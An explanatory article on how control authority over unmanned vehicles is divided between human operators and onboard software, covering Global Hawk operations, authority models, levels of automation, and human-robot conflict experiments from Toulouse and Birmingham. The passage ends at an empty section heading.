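# Who controls an unmanned vehicle: dividing authority between human operators and autonomous systems, and what happens when the division fails

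## What authority over an unmanned vehicle is and how it can be divided

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no driver or pilot on board. People control part of what it does from a distance, usually by radio, and software on the vehicle controls the rest. The split is rarely the same for every part of the vehicle, and it can change several times during one trip. Engineers have worked on how to divide control since at least the 1970s, when much of the interest was in remotely operated undersea machines. The problem now arises with military drones, ground robots and driverless cars.

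### One aircraft and the people who command it

The Global Hawk is a large reconnaissance drone that the US Air Force first used in combat in 2001. Once a crew has programmed the mission, the aircraft can taxi, take off, fly, collect images, return and land by itself. People on the ground monitor it and can change its navigation and sensor plans in flight, according to the Air Force fact sheet *Global Hawk*.

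A pilot at the aircraft's home base handles launch and recovery, and a second pilot elsewhere, in what the U.S. Air Force calls the mission control element, controls it for most of the flight. The second pilot works beside a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and radar but does not fly. A handover is a transfer of control from one person, console or machine to another. The two pilots complete theirs by speaking to each other, in what AFCENT, the Air Force's command for the Middle East, calls a "verbal affirmation".

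Software controls a Global Hawk's route until a pilot intervenes. In *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, Molinari, a Global Hawk pilot at Edwards Air Force Base in California, lists six commands for departing from the programmed mission. "On-track control" changes altitude and speed while the aircraft continues to steer itself. "Override control" lets the pilot set the heading as well. "Suspend" puts the aircraft into a holding orbit, and "go to" sends it to a chosen waypoint, after which it resumes the plan. The other two commands send it back to base or tell it to land. Molinari warns that suspend, go to and land do not guarantee that the aircraft will clear the terrain, so a pilot who uses them also becomes responsible for terrain clearance.

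Molinari's list has no throttle command. The pilot can request an airspeed no more than 10 knots below the programmed schedule, and the software works out how to reach it. This limit on the pilot's control mattered when bad navigation data upset a Global Hawk over California. *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018) reports that the aircraft stayed at full throttle with its nose well down, kept gaining speed after it had regained control of its roll, and broke up in the air. According to Molinari's briefing, a pilot whose aircraft is in this kind of unusual attitude can either wait to see whether it recovers on its own or terminate the flight.

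The division of authority is most complicated during landing. The RQ-4D lands itself, and if its software finds a fault in the navigation solution, the approach angle or the fuel balance, it breaks off the approach and climbs away (a go-around). *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (Cantwell, 2021) describes how pilots inhibit this function if the aircraft meets ice on the way down, because an automatic go-around would carry it back up into the ice. Inhibiting the function is an override, a command that stops the machine from applying one or more of its own protections. The pilot can still command a go-around manually throughout.

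Armed forces also divide control of a drone between units in this way. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* summarises a NATO standard that has five levels. Another unit only receives the drone's data at the lowest two, indirectly at level 1 and directly at level 2. At level 3 it may control the sensors, at level 4 it may fly the aircraft except for launch and recovery, and at level 5 it may also launch and recover it. In NATO's draft text, levels 3 to 5 are for operation by a unit other than the one responsible for the aircraft.

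### Automation, autonomy and authority

In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) distinguish "automated" from "autonomous", though people often use the words interchangeably. An automated process follows a sequence of steps that someone fixed beforehand. An autonomous process assesses the situation and makes its own decisions. They give the example of a cruise missile, which is automated because people made all its choices before launch, even though it flies a long way without help.

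By that test, much of what the Global Hawk does is automation, although the Air Force fact sheet describes it as flying "autonomously". In Cantwell's example, the pilot has programmed the aircraft to hold for three hours after losing contact and then return home. If it has only two hours of fuel left when it loses contact, it will circle until the engine stops.

Autonomy is also relative to someone and to some goal. A ground robot may be autonomous from its operator in how it gets around a rock but not in where it goes. Because autonomy describes only the machine, Tessier and Dehais prefer to work with authority, which applies equally to the operator, whose mistakes designers tend to overlook.

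Their definition runs as follows. Agent X has authority over resource R with respect to agent Y if X can control R to the detriment of Y. An agent is a person or a program. A resource may be something physical, such as a steering wheel or a battery, but Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, also count tasks, goals and pieces of information. Authority comes in three rising grades:

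- *access*: X may use R to pursue a goal;
- *pre-emptability*: X may use R as soon as X needs it, taking it from Y if Y already has it;
- *control guarantee*: once X has R, Y cannot take it away.

Authority always holds between two particular agents, so a robot might be able to take the wheel from an operator but not from that operator's supervisor. The two agents' total authority over a resource, such as the wheel, is fixed, so whatever one gains, the other loses.

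### Who can take the wheel from whom

A ground robot's steering, for example, is a resource that only one agent can use at a time. Mercier and colleagues set out the possible combinations for two agents, shown below for a robot and its operator. Two further states mirror the first two rows.

| Robot's authority | Operator's authority | When both want to steer |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Pre-emptability | The operator steers. The robot cannot, even if the operator leaves the wheel idle. |
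| Access | Pre-emptability | The operator takes the wheel at any moment. The robot waits to get it back. |
| Access | Access | Whoever has the wheel keeps it until they release it. |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Either takes the wheel from the other at any moment. |

In the third row, neither agent has the right to take control from the other. An operator who wants to steer while the robot is steering can only wait for the robot to let go, and the robot must wait for the operator in the same way. Mercier and colleagues call this cooperation. It prevents either agent from losing the wheel halfway round a bend, but it works badly if the agent holding the wheel has failed, because nothing in the arrangement then ends the wait.

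The last row shows the opposite problem. The operator takes over the steering, but the robot still has its own destination and an equal right to steer, so it takes the steering back, and the operator takes it again. No rule determines who keeps control. Mercier and colleagues call this competition and consider it inefficient or even dangerous.

On this analysis, an agent in control of the vehicle is guaranteed to keep it only if the other agent cannot pre-empt it. Both agents have this guarantee under access/access, because neither can pre-empt the other, but neither has it when both can pre-empt. A designer therefore cannot guarantee the operator control and also let the robot take it in an emergency.

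The second row is the usual compromise. The Global Hawk's heading works roughly this way, with the software steering until the pilot selects override. This rule settles who has control, but the robot may then have to replan. In an example from Mercier and colleagues, a robot is driving to a waypoint when the operator moves the joystick. The operator takes over the steering wheel, so the robot can no longer carry out its plan and has to make a new one.

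If it carries on with the old plan, the result may be an authority conflict, in which operator and vehicle pursue incompatible goals through the same control. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the simplest case, in which a drone's autopilot and its operator try to move it in different directions at once. Tessier and Dehais regard every state in the table except access/access as a potential conflict. It matters a great deal whether operator and vehicle both register that authority has moved. An operator may take over after spotting a fault, or the vehicle may take over because the operator is about to hit something or the radio has failed. Sometimes nobody has control, as when an autopilot disconnects itself and the crew does not realise it. Operators can miss such a change even when the display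 shows it, as most participants did in a Toulouse experiment with a ground robot.

### Levels of automation

An older way to describe the division ranks whole systems by how much the computer does. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10 the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and decides whether to tell the person.

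In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined this by splitting a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level. This suits the RQ-4D because a single level for the whole aircraft would hide how the division of work changes during a flight. On the approach to land, software handles all four stages. It reads the instruments, judges the approach, decides whether to break off and flies the aircraft accordingly. Near a national border, the pilot handles the first three because, as Cantwell explains, the aircraft has no automated awareness of borders, threats or its fuel state. The software only flies the turn that the pilot orders.

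Tessier and Dehais criticize such scales for several reasons. The roles cannot change within a level, and a short list of levels cannot match the variety of situations in a mission. The 1978 scale does not account for the difficulty of the surroundings or the vehicle's mission. A more serious problem for anyone building a vehicle is that the scales have no rules for switching between levels. A designer who chooses level 5 for cruising and level 10 for landing still has to decide who or what triggers the change.

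Some of this criticism faults the scale for failing at something it was not meant to do. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, explains that the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and that they were never intended in the original paper as design guidance. Many people used them that way anyway. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a defence of the levels by the researcher David Kaber, doubt that they are useful for designing or operating highly automated systems, or for predicting how people will perform. The levels remain a handy way to describe who does what, but they cannot establish who prevails when two agents compete for the same control, which is the purpose of the authority grades.

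### Who may change the mode

A control mode determines who steers the vehicle. In manual mode the operator steers, and in supervised mode the vehicle steers itself while the operator watches. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, describe three possible modes for landing a drone. The operator can land it by remote control, the vehicle can land itself with no way for the operator to intervene, or it can land itself while the operator keeps a veto and can disconnect the autopilot. Saget and colleagues treat the choice among these modes as a second level of authority, above control of the steering. For example, an operator could have full control of the steering in manual mode but no authority to select that mode.

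Tessier and Dehais distinguish three arrangements by who may change the mode. Under *adaptive* control, only the machine may change it. The machine's behaviour is well defined for situations its designers foresaw, and it can react faster than a person, but an operator who thinks it is going wrong cannot step in at will. Under *adjustable* control, only the human may change the mode. The operator can see trouble coming and take over, but may do so too late or for a bad reason. Under *mixed initiative*, either may change the mode. Tessier and Dehais think this is the best approach in principle if it is tuned properly, but they note that systems in earlier work may detect a conflict between human and machine without having a rule for which should prevail. The operator also has at least some idea of what the machine can do, while most machines have no model of the operator and are designed as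 if that person were a backup that never fails.

The Global Hawk is mixed-initiative in a limited way. The pilot chooses when to leave the programmed route, and the aircraft changes its own behaviour in response to a few fixed triggers, most importantly loss of radio contact.

### The radio link, and what counts as failure

All of the operator's authority passes through the control link, the radio connection that carries commands to the vehicle and sends pictures and instrument readings back. Latency is the delay on this link, either between an event at the vehicle and the operator seeing it or between a command and its effect. When the connection fails completely, the vehicle has a lost link and follows its lost-link procedure, which the crew has programmed in advance. The procedure may not start immediately if the vehicle has backup links to try first. Cantwell describes an RQ-4D that loses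 its main link near a border. While it tries its backup links, it keeps flying at 350 knots on the last course the pilot gave it, covering about a nautical mile every ten seconds, with a turning radius of more than five miles. Some crews therefore shut off the backups on purpose, giving up redundancy to be certain who is in command. The aircraft then either responds to the pilot's commands at once or starts its lost-link procedure, which in this case is an immediate turn away from the border.

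A link can also do harm by staying connected. In August 2021, a pilot's workstation froze during a Global Hawk flight in North Dakota, and the aircraft headed home on its programmed route. It did not descend on schedule because the pilot had not cut the link between the frozen station and the aircraft, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*. The accident board wrote, in a summary quoted by the British aviation safety charity CHIRP, that the aircraft was too high when it reached the final approach. It crashed in a field. The board valued the aircraft at about $64 million and reported no injuries.

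Mission failure can mean loss of the vehicle, failure to complete its task, or harm to others. The North Dakota crash was a loss of the vehicle but harmed nobody. A drone that strays over a border might take all its pictures and return undamaged, yet still cause serious harm. Authority conflicts, operator confusion and slow responses may lead to mission failure, but they are not mission failures in themselves.

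## A ground robot that turned for home while its operator was steering

Researchers at ISAE, the French aeronautical and space institute in Toulouse, staged an authority conflict with a real ground robot (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012, *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*). While a participant was steering it up to a target, the robot's software changed modes and began taking it back to base because the battery was low. The researchers predicted that the operator would miss the on-screen warnings and carry on with the target.

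The 13 participants were French defence staff who had operated robots before. Each sat in a closed room, unable to see the robot driving outside, and steered using video from its panoramic camera. The video took up the upper part of a 24-inch screen. The rest of the screen showed a map, a message panel, the current phase of the mission, the control mode, and the state of the battery and sensors. Participants wore chest electrodes and a head-mounted eye tracker throughout.

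### The mission and the low battery

The mission lasted about four minutes and had four phases. In the first, the robot drove itself to the search area. In the second, it scanned for the target, a metre-long black metal object with red stripes and a short text on each side. In the third, once the robot was close, the participant received a message to take over and compare the two texts, which read "OK" on the front and "KO" on the back. This took careful driving, because the camera had to be within 1.5 metres for the participant to read them. The fourth phase began when an experimenter triggered a low-battery event in the middle of the identification task. The robot then changed to supervised mode and headed for base by the shortest route.

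Three visual indicators changed on the screen. The battery icon turned orange, with "Low battery" beneath it. The mode indicator changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice. The mission phase strip changed from "Search target" to "Back to base".

In supervised mode, the participant controlled the robot only while using the joystick. When they let go, the robot resumed its drive to base. A participant who had not noticed the battery would see the robot roll away from the target for no apparent reason, bring it back, and see it roll away again. Tessier and Dehais class this as an arrangement in which each side can take the steering from the other. Mercier and colleagues point out that the software did not take the conflict into account and kept to its plan of returning.

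The participants knew what they were supposed to do. Before the mission, the researchers had described four hazards (a low battery, lost communication, lost GPS and a failed ultrasound sensor) and had everyone practice detecting and handling each one once. If the battery ran low, participants were supposed to let the robot return at once. The other three hazards never came up, and the researchers included them only so that nobody would be waiting for the battery to fail.

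### Nine of thirteen kept steering

Nine participants kept driving the robot towards the target, and four let it return home. All nine reported afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen, although they had 50 seconds to do so. None of them looked at the battery display during that time, whereas the other four each looked at it at least once.

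| During the battery phase | Nine who kept steering | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate above resting level | 16.77 beats per minute | 3.21 beats per minute |
| Share of gaze time on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Average number of display areas looked at | 3.11 | 7.75 |

Some of this difference must come from what the two groups were doing. A person steering by camera has to watch the video, while one who has let go of the joystick can look around and relax. Dehais and colleagues ran no significance tests on the comparison because the second group was so small. They did test the nine against their own earlier phases, and found that their heart rates rose and their gaze narrowed.

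The narrowing started well before the battery event, though. The nine spent a larger share of their time on the video in each phase than in the one before, and they were already looking at fewer areas once they took manual control. The steering task may have narrowed their attention first and the conflict narrowed it further, but it is hard to say how much the conflict added without a comparison group that kept steering with no battery failure.

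In each of the first three phases, the four who let go had looked at more of the display than the others and spent less time on the video. Their hearts also beat more slowly in the second and third phases. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such patterns could predict who will get stuck, but a larger study would need to test this because only four people let go.

In Mercier and colleagues' 2010 account of the same scenario, ten of the 14 participants persisted, even though seven of those ten had looked at one or more of the three warning signs. Five had looked at the mode indicator, three at "Back to base" (two of them at both), and one at the battery. The four who understood the conflict took 6 to 35 seconds to do so, and all of them had looked at the battery and at least one other sign.

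The mode indicator or the mission strip could show a participant that the robot was going home, but only the battery display showed why. A participant who had read "Supervised" and still wanted to identify the target had no obvious reason to give up. This lack of explanation may have been part of the trouble.

### Attentional tunnelling and perseveration

Attentional tunnelling means fixing on one display or task so closely that alarms and other information go unnoticed. *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) uses a definition by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, in which attention stays on one source of information, one explanation or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected loss from neglecting the others. By this definition, staring at the video is not tunnelling in the third phase of the mission, when the participant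 needs it to read the text. It becomes tunnelling in the fourth phase, even if the eyes are doing exactly the same thing, because missing the battery warning could now mean losing the robot.

Perseveration is continuing an activity after the reason for it has gone. Dehais and colleagues think that the conflict put participants under stress, which narrowed their attention. As evidence, they note that heart rates rose when the battery event came, although the task had not become more visually demanding. They also suggest that participants found it hard to give up identifying the target because it was the point of the mission, and people find a goal harder to drop the more strongly and the longer they have been committed to it. A third possible explanation is that operators tend to miss the first failure of an automated system when they have competing goals. The robot had not malfunctioned,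 but its behaviour may have looked erratic to someone who did not know about the battery. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be.

Tessier and Dehais describe the process as a vicious circle. An unexpected change of plan leads to an authority conflict, which narrows the operator's attention. The operator then misses the information that would explain the change, so the machine's next move is also unexpected.

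Another alarm may not redirect the operator's attention. To shift attention, a person has to disengage from one thing, move to another and engage with it. Brighter icons and louder tones help with the second and third steps, but Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) argue in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* that a person fixated on one thing fails at the first. They draw on a theory of attention by Michael Posner and Stanislas Dehaene, and on flight simulator experiments in which pilots responded to neither visual nor auditory alarms. They propose briefly removing whatever the operator is looking at.

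### Replacing the video with an explanation

The researchers ran the same mission with one change. When the battery event occurred, the video went blank for one second, then a message replaced it for three seconds, telling the participant that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. The video then came back with the explanation laid over it for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout. The researchers call this technique a cognitive countermeasure.

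According to Tessier and Dehais, 9 of 11 participants returned control at once. The other two kept driving. They said they had understood the conflict but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out.

Eye-tracking data give some evidence that blanking the video itself had an effect. In the one second before the explanation appeared, nine of the 11 participants looked away from the video area. Five looked first at the battery, three at the mission strip and one at the map. Dehais and colleagues found that this group spent 60.05% of its gaze time on the video over the whole battery phase, against 91.13% for people who got no message. Its average heart rate was 1.55 beats per minute above resting level, against 11.48 for the no-message group. But most of the participants who saw the video blanked had stopped steering, which would lower both figures by itself.

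The counts differ from one publication to the next.

| Publication | Kept steering, no message | Outcome with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues, 2010 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 12 returned control at once |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2011 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 11 let the robot go |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2012 | 9 of 13 | not covered |
| Tessier and Dehais, 2012 | 9 of 13 | 9 of 11 returned control at once |

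These are probably overlapping samples from one set of trials. In every version, exactly four people let the robot go without a message, and the average ages in the 2011 and 2012 papers fit the removal of one 23-year-old. With the message, Mercier and colleagues list ten people who released the robot immediately, one who took 26 seconds and one who held on for 50. Dehais and colleagues later dropped one of the original 12 because of trouble with the eye tracker. If that person was one of the ten, nine let go at once, one let go late and one never did, which would account for both 9 of 11 and 10 of 11. The four publications should therefore not count as replications of one another.

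### How much the numbers can bear

Nine of the 13 operators persisted, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 91% for the share of similar operators who would do the same. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that chance may have played a part. They attribute the small sample to the cost of running a real outdoor robot, which needs a team of technicians, and to the shortage of qualified people with time to spare.

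The statistical evidence for the message's effect is stronger. In the 2011 figures, 8 of 12 people persisted without the message and 1 of 11 with it. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.009). If the person who let go late counts as persisting, p rises to about 0.04.

The publications differ on how the two groups were formed, which affects how far that comparison can be trusted. In 2011 Dehais and colleagues wrote that they had randomly assigned 23 participants to the two conditions. Two other accounts, one by Mercier and colleagues and one by Tessier and Dehais, describe a first experiment followed by a second and don't mention random assignment. If the trials with the message came later, the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how smoothly the researchers ran the sessions.

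Even with proper random assignment, the comparison would not show which part of the treatment worked, because the blank screen, the explanation in the middle of the participant's field of view and the robot's stop all came together. No participant saw the explanation laid over live video, which would be simpler and would not interrupt the operator's view. The message also appeared at the moment of the failure and stopped a conflict from developing. The experiment did not test whether it could end a conflict that had already lasted half a minute.

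The 9 of 13 figure comes from a single type of event, a low battery that the researchers triggered when participants were busiest. The other three hazards could not have caused an authority conflict even if they had occurred. The result shows what can happen at a bad moment, but it is not a rate for conflicts in general, many of which would come when the operator was less occupied. The battery failure was simulated and no one lost a robot. The researchers measured whether participants gave up control.

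An explanation can make an operator aware of a conflict with the robot, but it does not settle who should have control if the operator still disagrees. The two participants who kept control after the message knew what the robot was doing and disagreed with it. They were wrong under the researchers' rule, but an operator who needs only a few more seconds to finish a task might sometimes be right to continue. Dehais and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulator experiment in which 2 of 13 pilots who received a countermeasure knowingly continued a dangerous landing.

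### Detecting tunnelling from the eyes and heart

Dehais and colleagues regard removing a display as a last resort, because even a short gap could be dangerous if the operator needs it. They would reserve it for serious hazards, such as an imminent collision, and would want a reliable sign that the operator needed the intervention. In the Toulouse trials the message simply followed the battery event, but a working system would have to detect the tunnelling first.

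Tessier and Dehais describe a detector built from the experiment's data. Over a set interval, it measures the share of time the operator looks at the video, the number of display areas looked at and the number of moves between areas, and combines these into a score for focus. It calculates a second score, for cardiac stress, from the heart rate and how much it varies. Rules written by experts then combine the two scores into one for tunnelling, which the display shows as green, yellow or red. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a reading can count as partly high instead of switching from low to high at a fixed threshold.

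Tessier and Dehais give the traces of two participants. One never understood the conflict, and that person's score rose from green to red during manual steering and stayed red until the end. The other did understand, and their score fell to yellow about five seconds after the conflict ended and to green about five seconds after that. Tessier and Dehais conclude that the output agrees with what they observed.

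But the second person's score had also gone from green to red during manual steering, before the battery event. At the moment of the failure, the detector showed the same warning for someone who was about to notice the problem and someone who was not. It distinguished them only after one had let go of the joystick, which already showed who had noticed. Wickens's definition is hard to apply in practice because whether a fixed gaze is tunnelling depends on what the person is missing. A detector therefore has to combine the gaze with information about the vehicle and the mission.

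The detector also depends on knowing where everything is on the screen. Regis and colleagues looked for eye measures that would work with any display. Their program labels each eye-tracker reading as a blink, a rapid movement or part of a fixation, and sorts fixations by length. They applied it to 22 of the 23 people from the 2011 paper. Eye speed, the share of time in very short fixations (under 240 milliseconds) and the share in slightly longer ones (240 to 320 milliseconds) all differed between the groups during the battery phase. The share of time in rapid movements and the ratio of fixations to rapid movements did not.

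Regis and colleagues treat this as a way of detecting tunnelling, but they compared people who got the message with people who did not. A third of the people without the message had noticed the battery. Everyone with the message had just lost the video, so some of the difference in eye movements may be a reaction to a blank screen.

Dehais and colleagues prefer eye tracking to heart rate for real-time use. They point out that heart rate varies a good deal between people and with emotion, and that changes in it are hard to detect over short periods. Eye tracking also shows where on the screen a person's attention is stuck.

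### Later work on sensing the operator's state

Later research still supports the general finding that skilled people overlook visible alerts when they are busy and that a suitable cue helps them. But later studies of operators' attention have not recreated the conflict over steering, so the claim that most operators will steer against a robot without knowing why it is leaving is still based on the Toulouse participants.

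The closest follow-up on countermeasures, *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020), tested 22 experienced air traffic controllers in two demanding 15-minute simulations, each with six alerts that aircraft were getting too close together. The usual alert is a blinking red label beside the aircraft. In one simulation, an orange-red tint also covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds, faint enough to read through. The controllers detected 57.9% of alerts without the tint and 69.4% with it, and their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds.

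The researchers had deliberately not told the controllers about the flash. Half the controllers worked out its purpose, and they detected 91.7% of alerts in the simulation with the flash. The other half took it for a software or screen fault, or for a deliberate distraction, and detected 47.0%. The researchers grouped the controllers this way afterwards, and those who were quicker to spot alerts may also have been quicker to connect them with the flash. Still, the result fits the Toulouse experiment, where the message gave the reason for the robot's behaviour and everyone understood it.

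Saint-Lot and colleagues chose a tint because removing information has drawbacks. In an earlier test they cite, controllers responded to alarms faster when a design removed information, but they returned to their main task more slowly and did it worse. The tint had no measurable effect on how well controllers guided their aircraft.

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a system that, unlike the Toulouse countermeasure, responds to gaze during the task. Twenty-five participants, mostly students in military programmes, each played a mission commander protecting a convoy with drones flown by three simulated operators. If the commander did not look at the right part of the display within three seconds of a drone being destroyed or the convoy entering a missile's range, the system cued them with a message, a colour change or a blinking box. Participants performed significantly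 better with the system on, even though 88% of them did not notice the cues.

In their gaze data, longer and more frequent fixations on the critical areas went with worse performance. A person can look in the right place without understanding what has happened, like the Toulouse participants who looked at the mode indicator and learned nothing from it.

People also differ in how their attention works, so a single detector may not work for everyone. *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots* (2022), which recorded drone pilots in real-life scenarios, reports that experts and novices differed in how much their pupils varied and how their gaze moved. *Attune* (2026) proposes calibrating the display to each operator. The operator watches video of two robots while an eye tracker records where they look, then marks what drew their attention away at particular moments. A designer can use the answers to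 adjust the display or the robots' behaviour. According to *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), studies of remote operation often measure workload with a questionnaire after the trial, so little is known about how a person's state changes during a task.

A few researchers have begun to use such measurements to decide who has control. *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024) uses a firefighting game in which a person drives a robot that puts out fires, and must also keep its water supply filled and in repair. An automated controller switches the robot between manual and automatic driving and turns alarms on or off. The researchers recorded heart and eye data along with the state of the mission, and aim to train the controller on stored data to choose when to switch. Such a controller could take over when an operator stops noticing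 alarms. It could also surprise the operator by changing modes mid-task, which is how the conflict in Toulouse began.

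## Experiments on whether the human or the robot should switch control modes

Researchers at the University of Birmingham have used a small wheeled robot to study who should change the control mode. In their first system, only the operator could change it. They then let software change it too.

### Operators who chose the mode themselves

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, had people drive a simulated robot to the far end of an 11-by-13.5-metre maze and back. In manual mode, they steered with a joystick, using a map and video from the robot's camera. In autonomous mode, they clicked a point on the map and the robot drove itself there.

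Each participant made three runs, in an order that varied from person to person: one in manual mode only, one in autonomous mode only, and one in which they could switch between the two by pressing a button. To make the robot's autonomous driving worse, the researchers added random noise to its laser rangefinder readings in one part of the maze. To distract the participant, they used another part of the maze to present ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. They told participants to prioritize the cards over driving. Each difficulty occurred once on the way out and once on the way back, but the two never occurred at the same time.

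Twenty-four people took part, and 23 produced usable data. All had first completed a training course in each mode without a collision, with both problems present. The table gives averages per run. The workload score comes from a standard NASA questionnaire, and a higher score means the run felt harder.

| | Manual only | Autonomous only | Operator could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
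| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 seconds per collision | 453.9 | 490.0 | 419.2 |
| Workload score | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Operators were faster when they could switch control modes than when they used either mode alone, and they had as few collisions as the robot did by itself. They found switching harder work than leaving the driving to the robot, and said it was "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun". They took about 40 seconds per set of cards whichever control mode they used.

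The experimental design favoured switching, because whenever the human or the robot had difficulty driving, the other did not. In a smoke-filled building, by contrast, smoke might blind the camera and the laser at the same time. Still, the operators had to decide for themselves when to switch, and with some training they judged well.

### How the software decided to switch

An operator who is absorbed in something else may not think of switching. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, therefore built software that could do it for them. It repeatedly compares the robot's progress with the progress it ought to be making:

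1. A route planner takes the robot's position, its destination and a map, and works out the best path and the forward speed the robot should have, *s*<sub>E</sub>. The planner ignores sensor noise and any obstacle missing from the map, so its estimate is optimistic.
2. The software subtracts the robot's actual forward speed, *s*<sub>R</sub>, to get the current error: *e*<sub>t</sub> = *s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>.
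3. It smooths the error, so that a brief hesitation doesn't count for much: *E*<sub>t</sub> = 0.06 *e*<sub>t</sub> + 0.94 *E*<sub>t−1</sub>.
4. If the smoothed error is large and the robot is not reversing, the software changes the mode, whoever is driving.
5. It then restarts the average, and cannot switch again for a couple of seconds.

If the operator lets go of the joystick to look at the cards, the robot stops and the error goes to its maximum of 0.1 metres per second. Starting from zero, the smoothed error takes 20 updates to pass 0.07, the researchers' original threshold for a switch.

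The researchers derived that threshold and the weight of 0.06 from the recorded runs of the 2016 operators. They replayed the runs through the software with many pairs of values and kept the pair whose switches came closest in time to the operators' own, with a penalty for switches that matched none. In a pilot test, the software switched far too often with these values. The researchers then replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy rules, under which an error starts to count as large at 0.065 and fully counts as large at 0.085. They also added the exception for reversing, because an operator backing out of a corner makes no progress towards the goal but is not failing.

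The software does not identify why progress is slow. It relies on the other driver being able to do better and on the operator accepting the change.

### Back to the maze with the same people

Sixteen of the original participants returned about seven months later and drove the same maze twice more. In one run only the software could change the mode, which Tessier and Dehais call adaptive control. In the other, either the operator or the software could change it, which they call mixed initiative. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with the same people's earlier ones, in which only the operator could change the mode.

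The average time was 418.5 seconds when the operator switched control modes, 392.3 seconds when the software did, and 374.2 seconds when both could. Workload scores were 43.6 with operator switching, 28.9 with software switching, and 33.2 with both. The number of collisions did not differ significantly.

However, the operator-only runs always came first, so everyone knew the maze better by the time they used the software. The researchers acknowledge that learning may have affected the results. The software also seems to have switched modes too rarely to explain a gain of 44 seconds. When both it and the operator could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in an average run, and for four of the 16 people it made none.

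The software may have helped without acting. Most participants trusted it to take over if they neglected the robot, and one remarked that "at least it will do something meaningful". That trust could have let them give the cards their full attention. A set of cards took them 34.5 seconds with shared switching, compared with 40 seconds before and 34 seconds when they were not driving at all. However, some of the improvement may have come from practice with the card puzzles.

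Operators probably switched modes more than they needed to. The software made only about three switches per run when it alone chose the mode, compared with about ten for operators choosing for themselves. Operators who switched often in the earlier study also switched often under shared switching (a correlation of 0.85), and how often they switched had no measurable relation to their performance.

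### Operator and software undo each other's choices

Chiou and colleagues then tested a real robot in the corridor and offices of Birmingham's computer science building. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the maze test. Each made one run in manual mode only, one with operator switching and one with shared switching. This time the researchers rotated the order of the runs, which mostly keeps learning from biasing the comparison.

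The robot had to visit three areas. In each, the operator looked for a hazard sign and a stuffed animal that stood for a victim (a meerkat meant the victim was alive, a teddy bear that the victim was dead), and afterwards marked them on a paper floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and weak WiFi in one office delayed the video and the commands.

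| | Manual only | Operator could switch | Either could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Mode changes | none | 9.1 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the software |

Operator switching was significantly faster than manual driving. Shared switching did not differ significantly from either. Twelve people are too few to show that shared switching was worse than leaving the choice to the operator, but it no longer had the advantage it showed in the maze.

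The researchers blame what they call a "conflict for control". Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, although they had no need to leave the middle of the room. Others took a long time to squeeze past the box. In both cases the software detected only that the robot was not getting closer to its destination, and it switched to autonomous driving. The operator, who had not finished, switched back. If the detour continued, the software could switch again, because the pause of a couple of seconds after each switch was too short to prevent it.

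This is the competition that Mercier and colleagues warned about. Unlike the operators in Toulouse who failed to notice that their robot had taken over, these operators were alerted to every change by the software with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. The alerts didn't explain the change, but an explanation might not have helped, since the operator was right about the sign and the software was working towards an outdated goal. Participants generally trusted the software, but many felt restricted by it and found it intrusive at times. Others thought it redundant because they could easily switch modes themselves.

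The more often the software intervened, the longer the run took (a correlation of 0.68). The interventions may have slowed drivers down, or slower drivers may have triggered more interventions.

Practice may make shared switching more comfortable. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), ten people switched control modes themselves and another ten shared the switching with the robot, over five identical runs in a simulated disaster site. Operators who shared the switching came to trust the robot more over time and increasingly felt that they and the robot understood each other. But the task was to drive to a known point and back, which gave operators little reason to leave the planned route.

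### Giving some reasons priority over others

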